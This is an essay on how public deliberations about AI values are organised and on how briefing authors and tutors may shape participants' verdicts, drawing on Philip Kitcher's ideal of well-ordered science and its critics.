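# Expert tutoring and framing power in public deliberations about AI values

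## How a public deliberation about AI is organised

A public deliberation about AI is an event in which ordinary people learn about a question of how AI systems should behave, discuss it and give a judgment. AI companies, governments and research groups organise these events, usually because they face choices that engineering alone cannot settle. They use older methods such as the citizens' jury, which the American Ned Crosby devised in 1971. Public authorities have since put questions about hospitals, city planning and voting systems to groups of residents. AI differs from most of those subjects because few participants know much about it and the organisation paying for the event often sells the product under discussion.

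### The questions

Most of the questions are about how products should behave. Stanford University's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) has a lab that has run several deliberations with technology companies. The questions about chatbots in CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* include whether designers should make chatbots human-like, whether users may have romantic relationships with them, which sources they should draw on, and whether they may use a person's past conversations to improve later ones.

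AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, raise further questions about permission. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked people how an agent should behave when it handles money or suggests medical actions. One possibility in its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* was an agent that asks before it acts, even if this makes it slower. Participants in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* considered how an agent should adapt to a user's culture. They compared asking the user directly with inferring the answer from location and language.

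Some proposals go well beyond product design. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly to deliberate on how fast the most powerful AI should advance. The assembly would be independent of the leading AI companies and of national governments.

These questions have a factual part and a part that no measurement can settle. An engineer can measure how many seconds a permission request takes, but organisers want the public to judge how long a delay is worth accepting so that people keep control over their own money.

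### The main forms

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot or stratified sampling, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. Stratified sampling matches the group to the population on traits such as age, gender, region and income. In *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2019), Farrell, Curato and colleagues consider it essential that members reach their conclusions after receiving information and discussing it openly, and that they represent the wider population as far as possible.

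A deliberative poll is a mini-public whose members answer a survey, read a briefing, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the same survey again. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, created the method in 1988. The commissioner, the body that ordered the event, receives the survey results from before and after the deliberation.

A citizens' panel, which many countries call a citizens' jury, is a smaller mini-public whose members hear evidence over several days and agree on recommendations. A citizens' assembly works the same way but with more people and more time.

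Online statement voting requires no meetings. In Polis, the best-known tool, people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. According to the Computational Democracy Project, an algorithm then sorts the participants into clusters. Participants do not have to be a representative sample or receive the same briefing, so the process is not a mini-public unless the organisers add both.

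The first three rows below give averages from Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, which uses 289 cases compiled by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The cases are all face-to-face events that public authorities commissioned. Companies have commissioned several AI deliberations and held them online, so the averages are a loose guide to deliberations about AI.

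| Form | Participants | Meeting time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days | Detailed joint recommendations |
| Citizens' panel or jury | 34 | 4.1 days | Joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Survey answers before and after |
| Online statement voting | Dozens to thousands | No meetings | Votes on statements and clusters of voters |

Scholars do not fully agree on what counts as a mini-public. Escobar and Elstub, in *Forms of Mini-Publics*, include deliberative polls. Farrell and colleagues hold that a mini-public should produce a recommendation and do more than survey its members, which would make the deliberative poll a doubtful case. The disagreement matters for AI because participants who write a recommendation together have much more room to say something the organisers did not expect than participants who answer a survey.

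### Why organisers brief participants

People who will never decide how a chatbot behaves have little reason to study the matter. Social scientists call this "rational ignorance", and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* starts from it. According to the lab, ordinary polls capture impressions that people have formed from headlines and sound bites. The problem seems especially serious with AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* cites, as a reason for its work, the "significant gap" between the technology that companies are developing and the public's understanding of it.

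Briefing also forces people to face trade-offs. In a quick survey, a respondent can ask for an agent that is fast, private and always under the user's control without learning that more of one may mean less of the others.

The lab makes the strong claim that the changes in opinion show what the public would conclude if people had the chance to become more informed and engaged. Much depends on what "informed" means, because two groups given different briefings would both be informed but might not agree. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's ideal of deliberators tutored by experts has the same difficulty.

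Organisers can inform participants without a written briefing. In the Citizens' Initiative Review, an American format in which a small panel assesses a ballot measure for other voters, political pressure led organisers to prepare no briefing documents. As Česnulaitytė describes it, participants hear directly from the rival campaigns and from independent experts, then edit and rank the evidence themselves. This works because a ballot measure has organised supporters and opponents, which are often missing for a question such as how humanlike a chatbot should be allowed to be.

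### From commission to report

In an invented example, a company sells an AI agent that finds and pays for flights, and wants to know when the agent must stop and ask the customer. The company is the commissioner, the term for a company, government or other body that orders a deliberation and receives its results. It will normally hire an operator, a separate organisation that recruits the participants and runs the sessions. Chwalisz recommends in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making* that the operator, not the commissioner, have the final say on process. Somebody makes each of the following choices between the commission and the report.

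1. The commissioner and the operator settle the remit, which is the question the participants must answer, with its limits. "When should the agent ask before it pays?" is one possible remit. "What may the agent do with a customer's money?" is a wider one, and neither invites participants to consider whether the company should sell the agent. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė pass on advice from the newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation: build the trade-offs into the question, avoid anything that a yes or no would answer, and do not lead people towards an answer. They also reproduce a warning from the Kettering Foundation, an American one, that an issue is unsuitable for deliberation if the organising group has its own approach to advocate. A company with a launch date may find that condition hard to meet.

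2. The operator decides how much time participants get, within the commissioner's budget. Chwalisz recommends at least four full days in person for informed recommendations, unless the organisers can justify less. Farrell and colleagues think one day can be enough for a simple matter, and warn that very long events lose some kinds of participant more than others. Participants who have only a weekend will probably spend most of it absorbing the material they receive, with little left for noticing what it omits.

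3. Somebody draws up the agenda: the list of issues and options that participants discuss or vote on within the remit. For the flight agent it might contain four rules: ask before every payment, ask above $200, ask only when the seller is new, or never ask but allow cancellation for an hour. An agenda can be much longer, and the one that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) used for a forum on AI chatbots had 38 policy proposals. A citizens' panel can often add options of its own. In a deliberative poll the organisers must fix the list before anyone arrives, because the opening survey already contains it and the closing survey has to match. Česnulaitytė accordingly calls the design "very rigid" and finds no room in it for participants to influence the process.

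4. An author writes the briefing materials, meaning the texts, videos and lists of pros and cons that participants receive before and during the deliberation. The author may work for the operator, for a university or for the commissioner. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, recommends a "content group" of experts with differing views. On its plan a project team appoints that group, and the project team includes representatives of the commissioner. So even under a model meant to keep the commissioner at a distance, the commissioner has some say in who informs the participants. The work is slow: in about half of the cases for which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data, the operator needed 12 weeks or more to prepare materials and plan the meetings.

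5. The same author, or another, composes the arguments for and against each option. For "ask before every payment", an obvious argument in favour is that the customer can catch mistakes, and an obvious argument against is delay. A less obvious argument against is that people who see many requests may stop reading them. The author decides whether that third argument appears, which side comes first and how vividly each one reads. Two arguments on each side look balanced on the page even if one pair is far weaker than the other.

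6. The organisers appoint an advisory committee, a group of outsiders who check the briefing materials and often suggest the experts. Its powers vary a good deal. In the consensus conferences and American citizens' juries that Escobar and Elstub describe, an external committee selects the participants, develops the information packs and chooses the facilitators. The Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* gives such groups a part in choosing the topics as well. Elsewhere the members read a finished draft and comment. Somebody chooses who sits on the committee, and somebody decides whether it may change the list of options or only the wording.

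7. The operator or the advisory committee invites the experts. Suppose participants ask whether it is safe to let the agent pay without permission. An engineer may talk about error rates, a fraud investigator about stolen accounts and a consumer lawyer about who bears the loss, and each can be right. Farrell and colleagues ask organisers to set clear rules for choosing experts and, where they cannot find anyone suitably objective, to balance experts with different perspectives. Small groups often draft the questions, which gives participants some control over what the experts talk about but not over who is there to reply.

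8. Somebody words the final vote. Participants could rate each rule from 0 to 10, rank the four rules, or vote yes or no on one of them. "The agent should need approval for payments above $200" and "The agent may pay up to $200 without approval" describe the same rule, though one stresses the check and the other the freedom. Panels and assemblies may instead vote on text that the members have written, by show of hands or secret ballot, or draft a statement that records where they still disagree.

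9. An author writes up the result. In a deliberative poll the organisers analyse the changes in opinion and decide which to put first. In other forms, as Farrell and colleagues note, the secretariat sometimes drafts the report and the participants sometimes do. Chwalisz recommends that participants have the final say over how their recommendations read. The commissioner then decides what to do with them. In most of the public cases that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė studied the recommendations were advisory, so a commissioner could adopt the convenient ones and drop the others. Their remedy is a public commitment, made in advance, to respond to every recommendation and explain any refusal.

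Real events do not always follow this order, and one person may make several of these choices at once, but earlier choices constrain later ones. For example, even an excellent panel of experts can do little for an option missing from the agenda, unless the rules let participants or experts add it.

### Supplying facts, framing and setting the agenda

The people who make these choices do three things that are easy to confuse, because a single page of briefing can involve all of them.

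Supplying facts means telling participants things that are true or false regardless of anyone's values. In the briefing on the flight agent, participants might read that the agent stores the customer's card number and that most airlines on its list refund a ticket within 24 hours. If either statement is wrong, a competent reviewer can find and correct the error.

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations or options stand out and others are played down or left out. One briefing could introduce the permission request as a chance to catch mistakes, and another as an interruption to a task the customer has already handed over. Both descriptions are accurate, so a reviewer who checks only for errors would pass either text. The reviewer would have to compare the two side by side to detect the difference. Framing can also be unintentional. An engineer who has spent a year making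 the agent faster may describe every pause as a drawback without noticing.

Setting the agenda means deciding which issues and options participants can discuss or vote on. Under all four rules for the flight agent, the agent can pay for the flight. If the list has no option for the agent to find the flight and leave payment to the customer, participants may never vote on that option, however carefully they debate the four rules. The gap would remain even if the briefing were accurate and even-handed about every option it covered.

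Providing information, framing and setting the agenda overlap. Choosing which true facts to include is a kind of framing, because a page about refunds draws attention to different things than a page about fraud. A strong enough frame can also act like an agenda, because few people are likely to choose an option mentioned only once, in a subordinate clause, even though it is formally available. Still, a fact-checker can catch a false statement, whereas finding a slanted presentation requires comparing it with other ways of presenting the issue, and finding a missing option requires knowing what else could have been listed.

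## Kitcher's ideal of deliberators tutored by experts

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, has worked on a problem much like the one that organisers of AI deliberations face. Ordinary people have a stake in what scientists study, but most know little about it. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Kitcher proposes an ideal called well-ordered science, in which research pursues the questions that informed and mutually engaged deliberators would choose. Mutually engaged deliberators care about one another's wishes and adjust their own in response. These deliberators are imaginary, and Kitcher uses the choices they would make as a standard for judging the research that real societies pay for.

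### Why Kitcher rejects both rule by experts and an untutored vote

Even if the goal of science is truth, it needs such a standard because there are far too many truths to pursue them all. Kitcher points out in *What Kinds of Science Should Be Done?* that anyone could state infinitely many truths about a single room over a single hour, and almost none would be worth knowing. Which truths matter depends on what people are curious about and what they need, so somebody has to weigh curiosity against health, one group's needs against another's, and quick results against slow ones.

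Kitcher doubts that even a representative group of scientists has the authority to decide the direction of research. Leading scientists would each draw up a different list of priorities, and tallying the lists would not show which projects matter most, because a valuable project may have only a few informed supporters. Kitcher would not give the choice to one very wise person either, since everyone sees only part of what people need.

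According to David Goodstein's 2002 review of the 2001 book in American Scientist, Kitcher uses "internal elitism" for scientists deciding alone and "external elitism" for scientists deciding together with the "paymasters" who fund them. Kitcher believes external elitism is the present arrangement. He objects that it tends to neglect the interests of less privileged people, according to Irzık and Kurtulmus in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, gives the example of the "10/90 gap", the charge that only ten percent of health research resources go to diseases that cause ninety percent of the global disease burden.

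Kitcher calls the opposite arrangement, in which research follows whatever ranking of projects wins a popular vote, "vulgar democracy". He fears that voters would favour quick practical results over work that pays off much later. *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) quotes his 2011 book on the danger of "myopic voters choosing in ignorance of the possibilities" and with no thought for other people. Kitcher proposes tutoring to remedy the ignorance and mutual engagement to remedy the self-absorption. Voters who had received both would still be ordinary citizens with their own wishes, so he can reject vulgar democracy without handing the decision back to scientists.

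Some reviewers doubted that these were the right alternatives. Dale Jamieson, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility*, calls the argument a "Goldilocks strategy", because Kitcher rejects two extremes and never has to confront the most plausible version of either. Goodstein defends expert rule outright. He argues that some scientists have a talent for picking problems whose solutions throw light on other problems, and that the present system tends to find and fund them. After a lifetime of explaining science to nonscientists, he also doubts that tutoring would work. His argument about talent is fairly persuasive for choices within physics, but it has little bearing on how to divide money between physics and malaria, which Kitcher's deliberators would also have to decide.

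### The procedure step by step

Suppose a society can pay for some combination of a malaria vaccine, a drug that slows ageing and a space telescope. In the 2001 version of the ideal, the decision would take five steps.

The first step is tutoring. A tutor is anyone who supplies deliberators with information. The deliberators, who together represent the different perspectives in society, arrive with their own preferences and learn what each line of research might reveal and what people might do with the results. Times Higher Education's *Democratic experiments* quotes Kitcher's aim, which is opinions "free of misapprehensions that contemporary science can correct". For example, a deliberator who arrived wanting to spend everything on ageing might learn how many children die of malaria. Kitcher calls the preferences people hold after this step "tutored".

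The deliberators then tell one another what they want and why, and each revises their preferences in light of the others' needs. Durán and Pirtle (2020) explain in *Epistemic Standards for Participatory Technology Assessment* that everyone tries to reach a consensus that represents all of them fairly, without having to sacrifice their own wishes to someone else's. The group ends this step with a weighted list of what it wants from research.

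Next, a panel of impartial experts estimates how likely each project is to deliver what the group wants. The experts might give the vaccine a one-in-three chance of success within ten years. They do not judge whether a vaccine matters more than a telescope. *Well-Ordered Philosophy?* (Jung, Kaiser and Seide, 2013) describes how the deliberators find these experts through "chains of deference". The deliberators defer to scientists in general, who defer to a field, whose members defer to a subfield and finally to individuals. When the chain splits because experts disagree, the deliberators in the 2011 version receive all the competing forecasts, with the grounds for each and the forecasters' track records.

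A disinterested arbitrator uses the group's weighted wishes and the experts' estimates to draft several possible research agendas. A research agenda here is a list of projects with a level of support for each. It is the outcome of the deliberation, unlike the agenda of a citizens' panel, which is the starting point. One draft might put most of the money into malaria, and another might divide it equally.

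Finally, the deliberators vote on which draft best reflects the community's wishes. By 2011 Kitcher had made voting a last resort. As Durán and Pirtle note, the deliberators in the later book first look for what is best for everyone and, failing that, for what everyone can accept. They take a majority vote only when they reluctantly agree that consensus is impossible.

Kitcher stipulates neutrality for only some of these people. In Jamieson's summary, the experts who make the estimates are "impartial" and the arbitrator is "disinterested". The deliberators start with their own interests, which mutual engagement is supposed to restrain. Jamieson uses no such word for the people who tutor them at the start, and Irzık and Kurtulmus find it surprising that Kitcher neglects the need to choose trustworthy tutors. Because of this omission, one could argue that tutors hold power over the verdict,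 since every later step builds on what they taught.

The 2011 book widens the ideal so that the deliberators represent all of humanity, including people not yet born, and also consider which findings society should accept as knowledge and how people should use them. In a review that shares the book's title, *Science in a Democratic Society*, Brown traces the change to Kitcher's worry that scientific authority is eroding, as disputes over evolution, genetically modified organisms and climate change seem to show.

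No society could hold such a conversation, and Kitcher does not suggest trying. In his 2001 book, he warns that imitating it across a whole population would probably be an extraordinarily bad idea, because real deliberators are imperfect and discussion takes considerable resources. In the 2011 book, however, he makes a practical proposal adapted from the deliberative poll. According to Irzık and Kurtulmus, experts would first present a representative group of citizens with a scientific consensus and the evidence for it. The citizens would then hear challenges to the consensus, followed by the scientific community's replies, and would keep asking questions until they had resolved their doubts. If all of them did so, they would report a unanimous verdict in favour of the consensus and explain it to the wider public.

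In this arrangement the scientific community speaks first and last. That may be reasonable when the question is whether human activity is warming the climate. Irzık and Kurtulmus still think one-way tutoring "smacks of indoctrination". They would choose tutors who have no conflicts of interest, tell citizens about the tutors' credentials and affiliations, and expect the tutors to take up valid criticisms and sometimes learn from lay people.

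### From research budgets to the behaviour of AI systems

Both books are about science, but Kitcher also applies the idea of an ideal conversation to ethics. As Brown reports his standard, people should accept an ethical conclusion if and only if it would be endorsed in an ideal conversation among all humans, present and future. The participants would be perfectly engaged with one another and would aim at a serious equality of opportunity for everyone to have a worthwhile life. Rules for AI behaviour are partly ethical conclusions, so the standard seems to cover them.

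In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) draw on Kitcher to argue that people should keep choosing research questions even if AI becomes better at research than they are. They compare this to an election, where an AI's prediction of the winner could not replace the vote even if it were certain. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes "epistocratic" ways of choosing the values of AI systems, which rely on people with special knowledge, from "democratic" ones, which rely on public input. It also warns that a procedure can use public input without being democratic. Its distinction resembles Kitcher's between elitism and vulgar democracy.

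Neither work applies Kitcher's procedure to a question about AI behaviour. The comparison below is therefore an inference from his account of science, and neither Kitcher nor these authors propose it.

| Role in the 2001 procedure | What Kitcher stipulates | Nearest role in a deliberation about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors at the start | No explicit neutrality | Briefing authors and expert speakers |
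| Deliberators | Mutual engagement | Participants |
| Experts who estimate outcomes | Impartial | Engineers and researchers who predict the effects of each option |
| Arbitrator who drafts agendas | Disinterested | Whoever writes the options |

Much of Kitcher's reasoning applies to AI values. The engineers who build an agent that buys flights know how often it makes mistakes, but that doesn't give them the authority to decide how much delay customers should accept to prevent a mistake. A quick poll of customers would have the faults of vulgar democracy, since few of them will have thought about stolen accounts. Kitcher's division of labour also fits, because participants can say what they want, such as control over their own money, and experts can estimate how far each rule would provide it.

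Kitcher's order of steps would change current practice, though, because his arbitrator drafts the options after the deliberators have talked and the experts have given their estimates. In a deliberative poll, participants can express what they come to want only by rating a fixed list of proposals written beforehand.

Other parts of the account transfer badly to AI. A society has to settle on one way to divide its research budget, because money spent on a telescope cannot also be spent on a vaccine. But a company can let one customer's AI agent ask before every payment and another's ask only above $200, so some questions about AI may not need a collective answer. Chains of deference may also end with people who have a stake in the answer. Many subfields of medicine have independent researchers in several countries, but the people who best know an unreleased AI product's error rates probably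 work for the company that wants to sell it, which makes impartial estimates hard to obtain.

The most serious difference concerns values. In Kitcher's view, ethics has no experts, only conversation, ideally free of factual mistakes and full of mutual sympathy. A tutor can explain how a chatbot stores past conversations, but nobody has the same standing to teach whether people should have romantic relationships with one. A useful briefing on that question could hardly avoid values, because its author would have to decide how much to write about loneliness, dependence and the freedom to choose one's own company.

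Kitcher also extended the ideal to philosophy, where Jung and colleagues raise a similar problem. Tutoring seems to require experts, yet Kitcher seems to deny that philosophy has any, and philosophers disagree so widely that a tutor would have to be highly selective. Deliberations about AI values probably face the same difficulty. The adapted poll from the 2011 book would not remove it, because there is no scientific consensus on how humanlike a chatbot should be.

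### Whether there is good reason to adopt the ideal

Keren agrees with Kitcher that science needs some standard but finds no argument that supports the one Kitcher proposes. In 2001 Kitcher appealed to the commitment to democracy that citizens already share. Keren replies that people can value democracy without wanting it to set the goals of science, just as they can value truth without making truth the goal.

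Keren then asks whether familiar reasons for valuing democracy apply to a conversation that never happens. Taking part in politics may improve people's characters, but nobody takes part in a hypothetical vote. Democratic decisions may tend to be good, but the wisdom of an imagined group is no use unless somebody can work out what the group would choose. If people could get all the benefits of democracy by imagining votes, there would be little reason to hold real ones.

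Keren argues that equality also fails as a basis, though it looks more promising because the neglect of poor people's diseases violates almost any version of it. A principle of equal rights will probably include a right to property, which would let people spend their own money on research that no ideal majority would choose. A utilitarian principle might give scientists a greater say over questions that matter only for the sake of knowledge, since the answers affect scientists' lives more than other people's. Citizens with equal political power might also adopt a principle of fair distribution that settles research priorities without a further vote. Keren answers Kitcher's later argument from ethics in a similar way. Even if an ideal conversation decides which ethical principles are true, one of those principles might assign the choice of research to somebody else.

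Real deliberations about AI escape part of this criticism because people do take part in them. Heidari and Mohseni's election analogy depends on this participation, since they hold that decisions draw their authority from actual human deliberation. By contrast, a committee or a machine could meet Kitcher's 2001 standard by reliably reaching the ideal deliberators' conclusions. Brown notices the tension and contrasts Kitcher with John Dewey, the American philosopher whose account of democracy Kitcher partly follows. Brown thinks Dewey would have preferred real engagement even if it led to different results.

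Keren's point about property seems to have more force for AI than for public research, because a company can claim to own its product. A natural reply is that ownership has limits when a product affects other people, and Keren accepts that owners decide only within certain constraints. He also keeps a smaller role for Kitcher's ideal. If ideal deliberators would reject a research agenda, something may have gone wrong, and the planners should check whose interests they have overlooked.

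### Whether anyone can know what ideal deliberators would choose

Even this modest use requires some idea of what the deliberators would conclude, and Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can have one. The argument starts from a distinction between ideal procedures and ideal answers. A fair election is an ideal procedure, because a country has to hold it to find out who should govern. Principles of justice are an ideal answer, because once philosophers have worked them out, nobody needs to repeat the reasoning. Larroulet Philippi classes the well-ordered research agenda as an ideal answer, since Kitcher wants institutions whose results match the imagined decision, so the agenda can guide policy only if someone can discover what that decision would be.

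The political philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice was one of Kitcher's models, designed his thought experiment so that one person could work out what its imaginary choosers would pick. The choosers do not know their own place in society, they all want the same basic goods, and they pick from a short list of principles. Even so, philosophers still dispute which principles they would pick. Kitcher's deliberators, by contrast, keep all their differences, represent all present and future people, and have to produce a complete list of projects with a level of support for each. Larroulet Philippi sees no reason to think that any individual could predict the result.

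Kitcher replied to earlier critics that they had confused an aim with the means of reaching it. He added that without some idea of the destination, reforms are "leaps in the dark". The first point does not address Larroulet Philippi's objection that nobody can identify the aim. Larroulet Philippi answers the second by citing the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can recognise improvements in justice, such as less gender discrimination, without a picture of a perfectly just society.

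Kitcher thinks the ideal does settle, for example, how to divide research money among diseases. Under the "fair-share principle", which Reiss and Kitcher apply to medicine, each disease should receive money in proportion to the human suffering associated with it. Larroulet Philippi answers that ideal deliberators might just as plausibly favour the people who are worst off, put equal effort into each disease, or spend more on diseases that are harder to treat. Nothing in Kitcher's description of the deliberators rules these out. The principle also would not help anyone choose between medical research and other research, such as between a vaccine and a telescope.

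Jamieson had a related suspicion in 2002, that Kitcher did not clearly separate his own views on science policy from the results his procedure might produce. Organisers of real deliberations face the same temptation, since a company that dislikes a panel's conclusion can always decide that the participants did not understand the material.

Larroulet Philippi thinks a real mini-public could not reveal the ideal answer, because no recruited group can represent every interest in the world, understand all the lines of research and devote itself to promoting other people's wishes. This casts further doubt on the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's claim that its polls show what a better-informed public would conclude.

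Questions about AI are usually narrower than a whole research agenda, and a list of four payment rules resembles Rawls's short list of principles, so predicting the outcome of deliberation may be less hopeless for them. But prediction is easier only because somebody has already shortened the list. Irzık and Kurtulmus accept that the criticisms about unknown outcomes and hypothetical democracy have force. They still think Kitcher's work is worth engaging with because the 2011 book makes practical proposals and revises the ideal with the aim of rebuilding public trust in science.

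### Who picks the question and who pays

A national debate on nanotechnology that France held in 2009 and 2010 makes the practical difficulties clearer. Gaillard (2013) compared it with Kitcher's steps in *The Governance of «Well-Ordered Science», from Ideal Conversation to Public Debate*. The National Commission for Public Debate, which ran the debate at the government's request, prepared and tested a large information file with a panel of scientific experts and a focus group of 15 lay citizens. Research organisations, environmental groups, trade unions and others added 51 contributions. This looks much like Kitcher's tutoring step, with a wide range of tutors, but Gaillard judged that the debate failed to reach the general public.

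Gaillard also points out that before any tutoring, somebody had to decide that nanotechnology needed a debate and where the field began and ended. Ideally the public would deliberate about that too, but then somebody would have to choose the question for that earlier deliberation, and so on without end. Timing makes the choice harder, because the public should discuss a new technology as early as possible, yet nobody can tell what it will mean until developers have built it. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

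Kitcher's imaginary deliberators can avoid the regress by considering all lines of research at once. Actual debates usually cover one field, so participants cannot weigh it against the alternatives. A company that asks the public about payment rules for its agent is in much the same position as the French government, because it chooses the question before participants arrive.

In France a public body chose the question, but Jamieson asked how the ideal would work for privately sponsored research, patent law and multinational corporations. Later critics went further and objected that Kitcher takes too little account of how commercial science has become, and that his ideal is therefore a poor guide to current research.

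Kitcher has a partial defence, since his attack on external elitism targets the influence of paymasters. His supporters could also restrict the ideal to publicly funded research, which Keren considers but rejects on other grounds. Under that restriction, the ideal would apply to little of AI, where companies pay for the systems and often for the deliberations too. Without the restriction, critics could still use the ideal to judge a company's decision, but Kitcher describes no mechanism that would make the company act on their judgment.

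### Teaching why questions came to matter

Durán and Pirtle use Kitcher's ideal as a guide for real deliberations and argue that citizens mainly need tutoring in why a scientific question came to matter, both to scientists and to society. Organisers, by contrast, often worry about whether citizens have learned enough technical facts.

The model for this tutoring is the "significance graph", a diagram in Kitcher's 2001 book that traces how a piece of research connects to the larger questions that make people care about it. One of these graphs centres on Dolly, the cloned sheep. The work on Dolly bore on the improvement of livestock and on how cells come to differ from one another, though it did not reveal general laws of how sheep develop. A citizen who sees those connections can judge how much they matter without mastering the laboratory technique.

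Durán and Pirtle count people as tutored when they feel able to deliberate and can explain their views to others. They do not want to test participants' knowledge. They examined citizen forums that discussed NASA's Asteroid Initiative in 2014, focusing on extracts in which participants debated how to explore Mars. They coded these extracts for how much information people seemed to need before they felt comfortable taking a position. Much of the discussion of values resembled what they were looking for, but they concluded that the organisers should have provided more background on how Mars exploration gained its significance.

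Durán and Pirtle also dispute the common reading that experts are the tutors. They think experts play a secondary part, answering when deliberators turn to them. Jung and colleagues, however, read the tutoring step as work that only experts of some sort could do, and Durán and Pirtle themselves grant that experts have to help map the significance of a question. Kitcher's significance graphs are also a weaker foundation than they once were because, as Brown points out, his 2011 book mentions them only in passing as an aid to communication.

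The proposal has some appeal for AI because a history could help participants understand what each rule is for, which a table of error rates would not. Participants considering payment approvals, for example, could learn how card fraud led banks to add checks and how online shops came to remove steps that annoyed customers. But a history is at least as easy to slant as a list of facts. Approval looks like a hard-won protection if the account begins with fraud, but like an obstacle if it begins with annoyed customers. Participants who had heard only one account might feel entirely ready to deliberate, and they would count as tutored on Durán and Pirtle's standard.

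## The argument that tutors control the verdict

A panel that has heard only about card fraud may choose different payment rules from a panel that has heard only about annoyed customers, and neither would know what it had missed. This possibility leads to a general argument about tutors:

1. Lay deliberators depend on tutors for facts about AI.
2. No briefing can include everything, so tutors select.
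3. Selection reflects judgments about what matters.
4. Different defensible selections can lead to different verdicts.
5. Tutors are not answerable to the people for whom the panel speaks.

Therefore the verdict partly expresses the tutors' values.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, tutors' values can affect a verdict no matter whom the tutors answer to. Premise 5 explains why this influence would be objectionable, since a public that could choose and replace its tutors would have less to complain about. The word "can" in premise 4 matters because every reasonable briefing in a particular deliberation might have led to the same vote, in which case the tutors' values made no difference.

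### What participants already know

Lay people sometimes know things that experts do not, which seems to count against premise 1. In *The Social Organisation of Science as a Question for Philosophy of Science*, Eigi (2016) uses Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, northern England. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986 contaminated their pastures with radioactive caesium, the British government banned the sale of sheep for three weeks. It expected the contamination to fall quickly, based on a model of lowland clay soils. But the caesium stayed mobile in Cumbria's acid, peaty soils, and many farms remained under restriction for years. Eigi attributes part of the problem to the experts' neglect of local conditions and practices, and objects that Kitcher asks deliberators only for their needs and values.

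People who use AI have local knowledge too. A customer of the flight-booking agent knows whether they read its permission requests or just tap "yes". But no customer knows how often the agent picks the wrong flight across all its users, or where it sends a card number. Premise 1 is true of facts like these, though not of everything relevant. It also doesn't imply that a panel must wait until its members are experts. Gaillard would settle for a reasonable threshold of knowledge, and warns that insisting on a proper education first can postpone a public debate forever.

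Participants with a thick file and time for questions can do much of the selecting themselves, so one could accept premise 2 and still think selection harmless. But people need some hint before they can ask a good question. A participant who has never heard that hidden text on a web page can trick an AI agent will not ask how often it happens. Kitcher's own account also requires tutors to select. In Kitcher's *Organizing Inquiry* and the chapter that follows it, tutors have to convey the "significance, epistemic and practical" of each line of research. Because significance depends on context, a tutor has to judge what matters before the first lesson.

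### Whether a tutor can select without values

Kitcher could answer that the tutor describes the means to ends that the deliberators supply. In his procedure, deliberators who have learned the facts consider how research might bear on goals they "antecedently adopted". If a customer cares most about not losing money, a tutor who chooses facts about losses is applying the customer's values.

The "value-free ideal", according to which science should be free of moral, social and political values, rests on a similar hope. *Science Policy Advising and Political Legitimacy* (Smith 2024) lists many defenders of the ideal, who think science needs this freedom to be objective and trustworthy. Smith rejects it because scientists and policy advisers need values to choose concepts and methods, and to decide what counts as evidence and how much is enough. Even an error rate for the flight agent involves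 such choices. If a customer asks for the cheapest ticket and the agent buys one with a nine-hour layover, an engineer who doesn't count that as an error will report a lower rate, and participants will see only the number.

The philosopher of science Helen Longino (1996) argues that data become evidence for a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. The same data can therefore support different hypotheses, and values can enter even when everyone accepts the data. For example, customers might approve 98 percent of the agent's payment requests. If they read the requests, this is evidence that the agent chooses well and could ask less often, but if they approve without reading, it is evidence that the requests protect almost nobody. A tutor who presents the figure with only one of these assumptions comes close to recommending a rule.

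Eigi uses a real example from the philosopher Hugh Lacey. Plant scientists who study seeds in terms of yield can measure yield accurately, but Lacey argues that this approach also makes the seed a commodity for companies to patent and trade, and leaves out its place in local ecology and small-scale farming. A farmer told only about yields would hear nothing false but would miss this context. Eigi finds a similar narrowing in Kitcher's own discussion of genetically modified crops, where he covers safety, patents and hunger but seems to treat biotechnology as the only serious option. Kitcher apparently didn't notice this narrowing, even though he wrote at length about values in science.

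A tutor's values do less damage when the audience shares them. Irzık and Kurtulmus distinguish "basic" trust, which an honest and reliable expert deserves, from "enhanced" trust, which also requires the expert to weigh the risks of error as the public would. In their example, three people advise a cautious investor to put everything into one company. The investor should ignore the adviser who knows nothing about investment, invest some money on the advice of a competent adviser who likes risk, and invest everything only on the advice of someone both competent and cautious. But a panel that represents the public will include both cautious and bold people, so no single tutor can deserve enhanced trust from all of them.

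### From different facts to different verdicts

Longino and Kitcher disagree about how far two good accounts of the world can diverge, and Kitcher's view suggests an objection to premise 4. In *Reply to Helen Longino*, Kitcher (2002) accepts that there are many useful ways to represent nature, but holds that all the representations that fit it are consistent with one another. If so, two honest and accurate tutors would never contradict each other. Someone could combine their lessons, and any difference between their panels would come from incomplete information.

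Longino favours a more radical pluralism, in which overlapping scientific accounts can conflict even when each meets a proper standard. Kitcher replies that scientists usually treat such conflicts as a reason for more research, and that nobody has produced a clear example his milder view cannot handle. In *The Third Way*, his discussion of Longino's *The Fate of Knowledge*, he calls her pluralism "unclear and unmotivated".

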